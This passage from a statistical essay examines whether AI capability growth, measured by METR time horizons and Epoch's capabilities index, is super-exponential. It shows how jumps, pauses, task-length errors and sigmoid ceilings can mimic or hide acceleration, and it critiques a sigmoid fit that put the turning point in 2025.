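The most direct test of identifiability was the fit with a finite-time singularity, whose date barely moved from the prior. The formulas for the standard error of $p$ and for the singularity date show why. With a doubling time of 4.3 months in the middle of the record, a hyperbola has its singularity around the end of 2028 if its exponent is one standard error above zero, and in autumn 2026 if it is two standard errors above. If the best estimate of $p$ were zero, data like these would count against a singularity before about 2027 but give almost no information about later dates, so a prior spread over the 2030s would barely change.

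The result still depends on the priors. AI coding assistants chose them, and the author considered them reasonable but did not test alternatives, reasoning that there was a lot of data. The data include many tasks, but only about 15 models provide information about the shape of the trend. It would have been worth checking how different priors affect the singularity date and the quadratic's curvature.

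The power curve does give some evidence of acceleration. It can be faster or slower than exponential, and its posterior favoured powers above 1, so under this model the data don't support slower-than-exponential growth. This is consistent with the singularity result, because the singularity date depends on how much growth accelerated, and the data can be enough to suggest acceleration but not enough to measure it. A single increase in the growth rate could also push the power above 1, and Korenblit found that a trend with a breakpoint in early 2024 fits about as well as a straight line.

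### Adding the models from before 2023

Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's original paper, pointed out that METR's data go back to GPT-2 in 2019. He expected some of the curves to fit the earlier trend badly, and guessed that the linear curve and a power curve slightly faster than linear would fit the whole period best.

The author then refitted all four curves to every model that METR had measured, and the largest gap in ELPD-LOO shrank from 6 points to 3. The longer record should have made the curves easier to tell apart, because it covers about 13 doublings instead of eight. By the earlier formula, the added doublings would cut the standard error of $p$ by more than 60%, even without counting the extra models.

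Part of the explanation is probably that none of the four curves has the right shape. With the older models included, the trend has a visible kink shortly before Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, which is hard to fit with a single smooth curve. The formula assumes that models scatter independently around a curve of the right form, so it overstates how much a longer record helps when the form is wrong. The author prefers to leave out the older models for this reason. That avoids the kink but shortens the record, and a good estimate of curvature needs a long one.

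Kwa's guess fits what METR found when it estimated horizons in other domains, from competition maths to self-driving. Doubling times ranged from about 3 to 20 months, but growth in every domain was consistent with an exponential or slightly faster growth, and none showed a slowdown. This supports an exponent that is zero or slightly positive, but doesn't narrow it down further.

### Errors in the human times

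The reanalysis treats the human time for each task as exactly known, so all its intervals are too narrow, as its author warns. METR has estimated how uncertain those times are by comparing repeated attempts at the same task and comparing researchers' estimates with times measured later. About 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. Averaging several attempts reduces the error, but long tasks rarely have even one successful attempt. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the January suite, reports that only five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times.

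Random errors of this kind can create curvature. Tasks with the longest listed times are more likely than others to have been overestimated, so the horizons of the most capable models come out too long. METR estimated the effect by adding noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but made little difference to models older than Claude Opus 4.5. METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain and can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. If only the last of 15 models on an exponential trend had a horizon inflated enough to need the 36% reduction, a fit over eight doublings would give a $p$ of about 0.04 instead of zero.

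An error shared across the long tasks would matter more. Tom Cunningham of METR points out that if researchers systematically overestimate or underestimate the lengths of long tasks, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. METR has replied to general worries about human completion times that random noise had little effect in its tests, and that even errors related to task length would hardly change the doubling time, because the lengths span a factor of about 10,000.

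But that reply is about the slope, which is much less sensitive than the curvature. Suppose the true trend is exponential with a doubling every 4.3 months, and the last two of 15 models have horizons twice as long as they should be. The estimated doubling time falls by only 8%, to about 4 months, but the estimated $p$ rises from zero to about 0.09, more than half the exponent of the 10% rule.

The direction of any such error is unknown. METR times only successful attempts, which may make long tasks look shorter than they are and so hide a real acceleration. There is some evidence against large overestimates. When METR capped every task length at eight hours, recent horizons fell by only 10 to 15%, and some remained above eight hours.

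METR's January revision of its task suite changed the curvature of the trend. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The doubling time over 2019 to 2025 stayed at 196 days, using the old figures for models from before 2023, but the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. The curvature increased because the recent trend became steeper while the long-run slope stayed the same, and this came mainly from changing the tasks.

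*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that METR's task suite might even have produced the 2024 kink. The shortest tasks are single steps, while the longer ones require many steps in a row. A small gain in reliability at each step becomes a large gain over the whole task, so longer tasks should separate models more sharply. Models improving at a constant rate would then appear to improve faster as they moved from the short tasks to the long ones.

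The reanalysis partly tests this argument, because it estimates a separate discrimination for each task. The kink remains when the reanalysis includes the older models, which suggests that the join between short and long tasks does not fully explain it. The test isn't conclusive, because the ability scale depends on assuming that success follows the same S-shape on every task.

### METR's correction and the end of the task suite

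On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted success curves. The procedure had penalized steep curves by subtracting a term that grew with the square of each curve's steepness, so all the curves came out slightly too shallow. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, and flattening a curve fitted mainly to those tasks moves its 50% point to a longer task length. For weak models, most tasks are longer than the horizon, so flattening the curve moves the 50% point to a shorter length. This is why the correction lowered recent horizons the most, by up to 20%.

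The reanalysis avoided this error by working from task results. But a prior that favours shallow curves has the same mathematical effect as a penalty on steep ones, which is another reason to test the priors.

Horizons near the top of the suite are sensitive to such details because no task is longer than 30 hours. For the best models, few results show where success drops below 50%, so the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve at shorter lengths. METR demonstrated this by editing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although the edit only improved the results, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper and it crossed 50% sooner.

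METR also found that giving all models the same steepness predicted left-out task families better than estimating it separately for each model. The separate estimates evidently add more noise than information, and for the newest models that noise directly affects the estimated horizon.

Results from newer models would normally separate the four curves, but even the linear curve, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025, passes METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurement in June 2026. METR's current suite is still Time Horizon 1.1, so testing the curves further requires longer tasks. Unless people have been timed completing those tasks, an error in the tasks' estimated lengths could again look like acceleration.

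## The acceleration since 2024: how jumps and plateaus imitate a growth exponent

On several measures, AI has improved faster since 2024 than it did before, and the kink that complicated the Bayesian refit is one example. This acceleration could reflect a positive growth exponent, but a single jump or pause in an otherwise exponential trend can produce the same curvature.

### The record

METR's estimated doubling time depends on which models the fit includes. The table gives the estimates for the original task suite and the January 2026 suite, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

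| Models included | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Later figures are close to the since-2023 value. Dror Poleg's online dashboard, which reads METR's results file and includes models up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. METR extended its suite again in November 2026, as reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the earlier plot showed a doubling every four months, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

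On a hyperbola, the doubling time falls at a constant rate, which is about 10 days every 100 days under the 10% rule. The periods in the table centre on roughly late 2022, mid-2024 and the start of 2025. On the January suite, the doubling time fell by about 11 days per 100 days between the first two dates and by more than 20 days per 100 days between the last two. This suggests that much of the acceleration happened in 2024, but the periods overlap, and the interval for the since-2023 doubling time is wide enough to be consistent with a steady fall.

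The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number, shows a similar change. The index behaves like a logarithmic scale. GPT-5 scores 24 points higher than GPT-4, and METR's time horizon grew from 3.5 to 214 minutes between the two models, so about 4 points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. A linear rise in the ECI therefore means roughly exponential growth in the time horizon.

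Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a new ECI record between December 2021 and November 2025 and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The best-fitting breakpoint was 8 April 2024, when the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, which Epoch reports as a 90% increase. The two lines had a better AIC than a single line (43.6 against 48.8, where lower is better). When Epoch resampled the data, 90% of the estimated speed-ups were between 1.3-fold and 3.1-fold, and 90% of the breakpoints were between March 2023 and August 2024. On METR's time horizons, Epoch found a smaller acceleration of 40%, in October 2024.

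### Three ways to read it

One reading of the acceleration is that growth is smoothly super-exponential, with a rate that was already rising before 2024 and will keep rising. On this reading, $p$ is above zero.

Another possibility is that the trend has a breakpoint, where developers adopted a better way of training and exponential growth continued at a higher rate. If so, the past acceleration gives no reason to expect more.

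A third reading is that the faster pace is temporary and comes from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. A company that uses little computing power for this training can increase the amount very quickly for a year or two. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the company's total computing power, it can grow only about as fast as that total.

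Epoch AI tested eight curves in April 2026, on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the earlier models, scored the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added another model and repeated the process. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best described the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of maths benchmarks. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

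The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. The other three measures concentrate on programming and maths, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. This pattern fits the idea that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, although WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change of pace. We can't tell from this pattern whether the faster pace will last.

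### How a jump bends the fitted curve

Suppose capability grows exponentially at a constant rate except at one moment, when its log jumps by $\delta$. Let $u$ be the position of the jump, measured from the middle of the record as a fraction of its length $L$, so $u$ runs from $-1/2$ at the start to $1/2$ at the end.

With evenly spaced models, least squares finds the curvature by weighting each point by $t^2 - L^2/12$, the amount by which $t^2$ exceeds its average. The jump raises only the points that come after it, so it adds this to the fitted curvature $c$:

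$$\frac{\delta\displaystyle\int_{uL}^{L/2}\left(t^2-\frac{L^2}{12}\right)dt}{L^5/180}=\frac{15\,\delta\,u\,(1-4u^2)}{L^2}$$

The same method shows that the jump adds $1.5\,\delta\,(1-4u^2)/L$ to the fitted slope $b$.

A late jump (positive $u$) creates false acceleration because it lifts only the end of the record. An early jump lifts everything except the beginning, which looks like slowing. A jump exactly in the middle makes the trend look steeper but adds no curvature. The effect on curvature is largest when the jump comes 21% or 79% of the way through the record.

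For example, take a six-year record with a doubling every seven months, so that $b$ is 1.19 per year. A fourfold jump ($\delta = \ln 4 = 1.39$) that comes 79% of the way through adds curvature of

$$\frac{15 \times 1.39 \times 0.289 \times 0.667}{36} \approx 0.11$$

The 10% rule implies almost exactly this much curvature at the same growth rate. The jump also raises the fitted slope to 1.42, so the estimated exponent is $p = 2 \times 0.11/1.42^2 \approx 0.11$. Each doubling then appears to take about 7% less time than the last, and the fitted curve reaches a singularity 3.4 years after the last model, although the true trend has none.

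The formula assumes a continuous record. With 15 evenly spaced models, the last three after the jump, the added curvature is 0.10 and the apparent shrink rate is still about 7%.

Noise makes the mistake hard to detect. With the scatter assumed earlier, curvature of 0.11 is 2.3 times its standard error, so it would often be statistically significant and look like real acceleration. The correct curve, an exponential with a jump, would have a log-likelihood only about 2 higher than the quadratic's, and the AIC penalty for its extra parameter would cancel half of that.

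The error shrinks at first as the record grows, because new models move the jump from late in the record towards the middle. In the example, the estimated $p$ falls from 0.11 to 0.06 after one more year of exponential growth, and to 0.03 after two. When the record is about nine and a half years long, the jump is in the middle and the estimate is zero. After that, the estimate becomes negative.

If growth stops for $d$ years and then resumes, all later models are lower by $bd$ than they would have been, so a short plateau acts like a jump of $-bd$. It creates false acceleration if it comes early in the record and false slowing if it comes late. In the same six-year record, a one-year plateau centred 21% of the way through adds curvature of about 0.09, a little less than the fourfold jump did. But it also lowers the fitted slope, and $p$ depends on the curvature divided by the slope squared,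 so doublings appear to shorten by about 12% each.

If a pause follows a leap and offsets it, the errors they introduce into the estimated exponent also largely cancel, as long as the record includes both. A record that starts at the top of the leap includes only the pause, so nothing offsets the pause's error.

A temporary boost to growth also has the same lasting effect as a jump. If the doubling time drops from seven months to four for two years and then returns to seven, capability stays about six times above the old trend. A breakpoint where the growth rate rises by $\Delta b$ adds curvature of $15\,\Delta b\,(1/4-u^2)^2/L$. This is positive wherever the breakpoint comes, so fitting a hyperbola to two successive exponentials, the second faster than the first, always gives a positive exponent. The growth modes in Hanson's model of economic history produce the same misleading result.

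### The year after GPT-4

The average of 8.3 points a year in Epoch's slow period, before April 2024, combines rapid growth with a year of almost none. From Gopher, a DeepMind model of December 2021, to GPT-4 in March 2023, the best ECI score rose by 22 points, or 17 a year. (The rate is 13 a year if measured from GLaM, a Google model that came out five days after Gopher and scored 5 points higher.) GPT-4 alone added 7 points to the record. The first model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, came out almost a year later and added less than one point.

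The table shows how that year affects a quadratic fitted to Epoch's published scores. The curvature is the coefficient of $t^2$, in ECI points per year squared, and is listed with its standard error. The 10% rule would give a curvature of roughly 2 to 3, depending on the growth rate.

| Record-setting models included | Number | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to November 2025 | 17 | 1.3 ± 0.6 |
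| The same, with the flat year cut out | 17 | 0.1 ± 0.7 |
| March 2023 (GPT-4) to June 2026 | 18 | 2.5 ± 0.7 |
| February 2024 (Claude 3 Opus) to June 2026 | 17 | −1.3 ± 0.8 |
| September 2024 to June 2026, reasoning models only | 13 | 1.3 ± 1.2 |

The second row removes the flat year by shifting Claude 3 Opus and every later model 352 days earlier. The curvature then almost disappears, leaving a straight line that rises 15.4 points a year, practically the same rate Epoch found after its breakpoint.

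Epoch did not compare its breakpoint fit with a smooth curve. A quadratic fitted to the same 17 AI models has an AIC of 46.1, which is better than the single line's but worse than the breakpoint fit's 43.6. Steady growth with one pause does better than all three, with an AIC of 36.2. The pause and breakpoint fits each have four adjustable parameters, and the data are about 40 times as probable under the pause fit as under the breakpoint fit.

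That comparison favors the pause too much, because the idea of fitting a pause came from looking at these data. The result also depends on models from before 2023, whose scores are very uncertain. Epoch's interval for GPT-3.5, for example, runs from 104 to 122. Still, the ECI record clearly doesn't require a lasting change in the growth rate in 2024. The date of the breakpoint is also consistent with a pause, since Epoch's 90% range for it begins three days after GPT-4's release and covers the whole flat year.

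In the record of 18 models that starts with GPT-4, removing GPT-4 alone changes the estimate from an approaching singularity to a slowdown. With GPT-4 included, the curvature is 2.5, so each doubling takes about 12% less time than the last, converted at 4 points per doubling. Without GPT-4, the curvature is −1.3 and each doubling takes about 4% longer.

The slowdown isn't reliable either. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, about a quarter of the way through the record that starts with Claude 3 Opus. Epoch AI's September 2026 trend lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, are 4.7 points apart at the time o1-preview and o1-mini came out. By the formula above, a jump of that size and position would alone add curvature of about −2.6.

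Using only reasoning models avoids both the flat year and the jump. Epoch describes these models' progress as linear, at 14 points a year. But 13 models over 21 months are too few to measure curvature well, and the estimate of 1.3 is about one standard error from both zero and the value the 10% rule implies. If neighbouring models share errors, the real uncertainty is larger.

The flat year also affects Epoch's comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models. Epoch finds that non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year, less than half the rate for reasoning models. The non-reasoning trend runs from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, so it starts with the flat year. Without GPT-4, non-reasoning models improved by 10.8 points a year, and reasoning models improved only 1.3 times as fast.

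### What the pause explains in METR's data

METR's horizons have a flat stretch in the same place. In the January 2026 table, the horizon is 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version. The small difference is less surprising because both are versions of the same model.

In Korenblit's extension of the Bayesian refit, the slope of the trend with a breakpoint in early 2024 rises more than sevenfold there, from 0.41 to 3.14. He compared this trend with a straight line by stacking, which finds the mixture of models that best predicts results left out of the fit. The breakpoint received 64% of the weight and the straight line 36%, which Korenblit called only a lean towards the breakpoint.

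The sevenfold change is much larger than the 40% that Epoch found in METR's data. One likely reason is that the record Korenblit extended begins with GPT-4, so a slow segment ending in early 2024 covers little more than the flat stretch. Its slope is close to zero, which makes the later slope look many times steeper.

The acceleration in METR's data, unlike the one in the ECI, remains when the flat stretch is left out. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, the horizon doubled every six or seven months. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled every 3.8 months. This comparison skips most of 2023. It depends on GPT-2's horizon, though, which METR measured with very short tasks unlike those it uses for recent models.

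The two records confirm each other less than their similar dates suggest, because they cover many of the same models. A change in how developers trained those models would appear in both. Benchmark designers also choose tasks that separate the best models at the time, which could make progress look faster on both scales.

### A second acceleration in 2026

Evidence from inside Anthropic points to a more recent speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers any figure from 1.3 to 3 times possible. Anthropic's own benchmark index showed a 1.9-fold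 speed-up (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty. If that is right, AI is speeding up its own progress, which is what a positive exponent describes. The midpoints of the two periods are about 15 months apart, or roughly four doublings at the recent pace. A growth rate that rises 1.9-fold over four doublings corresponds to a $p$ of $(\log_2 1.9)/4$, or about 0.23. Across the interval for the speed-up alone, $p$ ranges from 0.15 to 0.37.

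This estimate has the same weakness as the fits above. METR warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to the normal rate would look like acceleration. It adds that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that the index may overstate the real improvement. Outsiders can't examine the case in detail because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

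The apparent acceleration could also be a single jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a one-off jump at Claude Mythos, after which progress continued at the old rate. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they are also above the old trend line. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold. But models would also stay above the old line after a single jump. To show a steeper slope, their distance above the line has to keep growing.

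In Epoch's public scores, the size of the acceleration depends heavily on the endpoint. Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by 22 points a year to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, 1.7 times as fast. Ending instead with Claude Opus 5, which came out six weeks after Fable 5 and scored slightly lower, reduces the ratio to 1.4. Some of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with competitors, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 3 points behind GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 set an industry record.

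### What later models could settle

The three readings of the 2024 acceleration imply different future paths. Suppose the horizon now doubles every four months. The table shows how many times longer the horizon becomes if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, if the doubling time stays constant, or if it returns to seven months after one year.

| Months from now | Smooth acceleration | Constant faster pace | Boost ends after a year |
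|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 18 | 51 | 23 | 14 |
| 24 | 415 | 64 | 26 |

After one year, the paths differ by less than the usual scatter of a single model. After two years, the smooth acceleration path is more than six times as high as the constant pace path, and a few models would be enough to show the difference. The constant pace path is only two and a half times as high as the path on which the boost ends, so telling those two apart would take more models or more time.

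A forecaster can also watch how the estimated exponent changes as new models are added to the data. If $p$ is positive and constant, the estimate should become more precise without moving steadily in one direction. If the positive estimate came from a jump or an early pause, it should shrink towards zero. The test needs a fixed starting date, because moving the start past GPT-4 changed the sign of the curvature on the ECI.

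METR's November suite adds some of the longer tasks that these tests need, and more open-ended work. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Such tasks could help test whether reinforcement learning caused the acceleration. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is hard to check, so if it was the cause, progress on work that requires judgement should have sped up less than progress in coding. The November results show that models are still weak at such work, but not how fast they are improving. Measuring the rate of improvement will require testing several generations of models on the same tasks.

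## A sigmoid fit that put the turning point in the past

The fits so far disagree about how quickly growth in AI capability is speeding up. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) used METR's data to argue that growth may already be slowing. The machine-learning conference ICML lists their work under a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show how fragile forecasts of it are.

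### The fitted curve

They took the 15 models that METR had marked as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November 2025. To the 50% horizons of these models they fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling:

$$H(t) = \frac{\gamma}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the ceiling, $k$ is the growth rate at the start, and $t_0$ is the inflection point, after which the horizon gains fewer minutes each month. The best fit put the inflection on 6 June 2025, five months before the last model.

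Ge and colleagues don't report the sigmoid's ceiling, but it can be estimated. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at the inflection, and METR's best horizons in June 2025 were around 100 minutes, which suggests a ceiling of around 200 minutes. Refitting the curve to METR's published horizons, with the inflection fixed at Ge and colleagues' date, gives a ceiling of about 205 minutes and a mean squared error close to the 27.4 they report. If the curve were right, no AI would ever have a 50% horizon much above three and a half hours.

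METR's exponential has a mean squared error of 340 on the same data, but this comparison repeats the mistake gjm found in the hyperbolic fit. The errors are measured in minutes, and only the sigmoid was fitted to minimise them. Refitting an exponential to the raw minutes gives a mean squared error of about 90. The sigmoid still does better, though it has one more adjustable parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison isn't fair.

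The oldest models again have little influence on the fit. In the refitted sigmoid, the horizon doubles every 85 days at first, so extending the curve backwards gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 15 seconds, whereas METR measured about 4 minutes. For GPT-2, the curve gives less than a ten-thousandth of a second, compared with METR's 2 seconds.

Fitting the sigmoid on a logarithmic scale moves the turning point indefinitely far into the future. A sigmoid always bends downwards on that scale, while METR's record since 2019 bends slightly upwards, so the best fit is close to a straight line, with a ceiling that tends to infinity. The date of the turning point therefore depends mainly on whether the analyst measures errors in minutes or as proportions, and proportions suit these data better.

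Ge and colleagues say METR claimed that a fitted sigmoid has its inflection point far in the future. Kwa and colleagues make a weaker claim in their appendix on alternative curves, where they write that without any sign of the trend levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

### Growth from a chain of technologies

Ge and colleagues also argue that a long exponential trend can consist of several technologies that each levelled off, which is a better argument than the single sigmoid. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post that criticises their fit, gives the airspeed record as an example. Propellers, turbojets and later engines each improved until they reached their limits, and a better technology replaced them. The record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next technology.

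Suppose capability is a sum of sigmoids, one for each technology, and each new technology has twice the ceiling of the last and arrives six months later. Apart from some ripples, the total doubles every six months. If each gap between arrivals is instead 10% shorter than the one before, the total follows the 10% rule, with $p \approx 0.15$. The total levels off once new technologies stop arriving, and we couldn't tell from the earlier data which technology would be the last.

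Ge and colleagues' second model has two technologies, which multiply instead of adding:

$$H = \gamma_1 \, b(t)\,\bigl[1 + \gamma_2\, r(t)\bigr]$$

The base capability $b$ and the reasoning capability $r$ are both sigmoids, and the bracket equals 1 for models without reasoning training. On this account, base models improved exponentially until scaling them up became too expensive. Reasoning training, which began with o1-preview in September 2024, then kept overall growth going. When the model is fitted to METR's results on individual tasks, base capability has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning capability on 6 June 2026. This allows several more months of fast growth than the single sigmoid.

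They also tried exponentials for $b$ and $r$, which gave a mean squared error of 2,875, compared with 204 for the sigmoids. They take this as a sign that sigmoid growth is more plausible within their model. But the errors are again measured in minutes, so missing only the newest of the 15 models by 208 minutes would produce the whole 2,875.

They support the model with a theorem about a product of $k$ sigmoids whose inflections are evenly spaced. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection and levels off after the last. In between, its growth rate drops by the same amount at each inflection. The growth rate never rises, because the logarithm of every sigmoid bends downwards and so does the sum of those logarithms, so the theorem can't account for the upward bend in METR's record.

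The growth rate can rise for a while in the fitted model because of the 1 in the bracket, since reasoning adds almost nothing until $\gamma_2 r$ is comparable to 1. Whether capability later levels off depends on whether a third technology arrives. Ge and colleagues fairly point out that METR's extrapolation amounts to a prediction that breakthroughs will continue. But their own model assumes that there won't be any more, and the time horizons contain no evidence about either assumption.

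### The horizons since then

Ge and colleagues wrote that later data should decide which models forecast better. Some of those data already existed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last AI model in their dataset and eleven weeks before the date on their preprint. METR measured Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes, while the sigmoid gives about 165 minutes for its release date.

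METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 extends down to 109 minutes, so this model alone doesn't show that the ceiling is wrong. But the fit put the turning point in the past only because its data stopped at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Adding Claude Opus 4.5 moves the turning point beyond the end of the data, even with errors measured in minutes.

Comparing the ceiling with 2026 models requires converting it to METR's January 2026 task suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. The same increase would put the ceiling at about 5.3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is more than twice that, at about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview's is at least three times that, at 16 hours or more. METR's estimates for the newest models are rough, but excluding its public tasks or correcting for noise in the human times still leaves Claude Opus 4.6 above seven hours. The exponential, starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes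 and doubling every 131 days, came much closer, giving 9.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's release compared with 4.7 for the converted sigmoid.

The easy gains that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes don't justify the fit either. On METR's original suite, the best horizon rose within that range, from 8.6 to 29 minutes, between November 2023 and October 2024. It then rose tenfold in the next 13 months, even though the tasks were harder.

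Models have passed the fitted ceiling, and the fit was wrong to put the inflection in June 2025. This refutes that fit but not sigmoids in general. A sigmoid with a ceiling of 1,000 hours would describe every horizon METR has measured about as well as an exponential does. But a forecaster can always raise the ceiling after models pass it, so a sigmoid forecast is testable only if the forecaster states the ceiling in advance and gives it up when it fails.

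The model with two technologies is harder to test. After June 2026 both of its sigmoids are past their midpoints, so neither can double again, and the horizon of reasoning models can rise less than fourfold from its level then. But METR's plot ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026, as Nguyen and Fithian note. METR also excludes models with horizons above 16 hours from its trend fits, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows the same rule in its projections. Such a fit cannot reveal a ceiling above 16 hours. Analysts could also mistake the limit of the task suite for a limit on AI.

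*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists Ge and colleagues' fit first among sigmoids that forecasters predicted too early, ahead of repeated predictions that solar deployment was about to level off. For a trend that nobody understands, it defaults to Lindy's Law, under which a process is expected to last about as long again as it already has. Under this rule, if AI's current trend began in 2019 and is seven years old, the chance that it ends within two years is $2/(7+2)$, or 22%.

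This depends on which trend the forecaster counts. The fast growth of reasoning models was only about a year and a half old in spring 2026, and the same rule gives 57% for that trend. The rule also predicts only a change in the trend's shape, which could be an acceleration.

### Why a ceiling stays hidden

Let $E$ be the exponential that a sigmoid follows at the start. The sigmoid is then exactly

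$$H = \frac{E}{1 + E/\gamma}$$

so the ceiling enters only through $E/\gamma$, which is tiny while the horizon is far below the ceiling. The table follows three horizons that start at about one hour and initially double every four months.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 3 | 512 | 339 | 84 |

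After one year, the lowest horizon is only 7% below the highest. With the scatter assumed earlier, a factor of 1.6, nobody could tell a ceiling of 100 hours from a ceiling of 1,000 hours or from no ceiling. The lowest curve passes its inflection about two and a half months after year two, where it is still only a factor of two below the exponential, or 1.4 times the typical scatter. A forecaster would need several models from after the inflection to be confident that it had happened. This is also why the saturating curve in the Bayesian comparison could fit about as well as the others.

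Epidemiologists faced the same difficulty in the spring of 2020. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, modelled an outbreak in which a lockdown moves some people out of reach of infection. A strong enough lockdown makes cases peak and fall, while a weaker one only slows their exponential growth. The curve bends downwards either way, so a bend alone doesn't show that a peak is coming.

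They fitted the model to Spain's active cases from 1 to 29 March. It matched the past well but gave only a 26% chance that cases would peak under the measures then in force. The 95% range ran from cases flattening to growing exponentially. Cases did peak around 18 April, but Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, so the peak doesn't show that 26% was too low.

Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues repeated the fit on complete, noise-free data generated from the model itself, and the possible paths still diverged quickly. Adding more days of data didn't always narrow the range of paths.

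*An Efficient COVID-19 Prediction Model* fitted a sigmoid to Spain's total cases on 4 April 2020 and estimated a ceiling of 153,700, with a 95% interval from 149,400 to 157,900. The curve explained 99.96% of the variance, but Spain's confirmed total passed 200,000 later that month. Like von Foerster's margin on the date of doomsday, the interval measured the uncertainty only on the assumption that the curve had the right shape.

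### A positive exponent below a ceiling

A ceiling lowers the growth exponent. If $x = H/\gamma$ is the fraction of the ceiling that the horizon has reached, the growth rate of a sigmoid is $k(1 - x)$. Dividing its curvature on a logarithmic plot by the square of its growth rate, as before, gives a local exponent of

$$p_{\text{local}} = -\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The exponent is −0.01 at one per cent of the ceiling, −0.11 at ten per cent and −1 at the inflection point. Ge and colleagues' curve therefore implies an exponent of −1 in June 2025, while titotal's hyperbola, fitted to an earlier version of METR's data, has a constant exponent of 0.126.

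The two features can also occur together. Suppose that capability feeds back into growth but there is still a limit:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = aH^{1+p}\left(1 - \frac{H}{\gamma}\right)$$

The local exponent is now $p - x/(1-x)$. It stays positive until $x$ reaches $p/(1+p)$, which is 13% of the ceiling for $p = 0.15$. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, the relative growth rate would keep rising until the horizon reached 130 hours, far longer than METR's January suite can measure reliably. Before that point, a forecaster who fitted a hyperbola would correctly find a positive exponent but wrongly predict a singularity.

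The ceiling also biases the estimate of $p$ downwards. When the trend is at five per cent of the ceiling, a true exponent of 0.15 appears as a local exponent of about 0.10. A forecaster who adds a ceiling to the fit to remove this bias must estimate both parameters from the same slight curvature. A larger $p$ with a lower ceiling can then fit about as well as a smaller $p$ with a higher ceiling.

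## Estimating the exponent from research inputs instead of the trend

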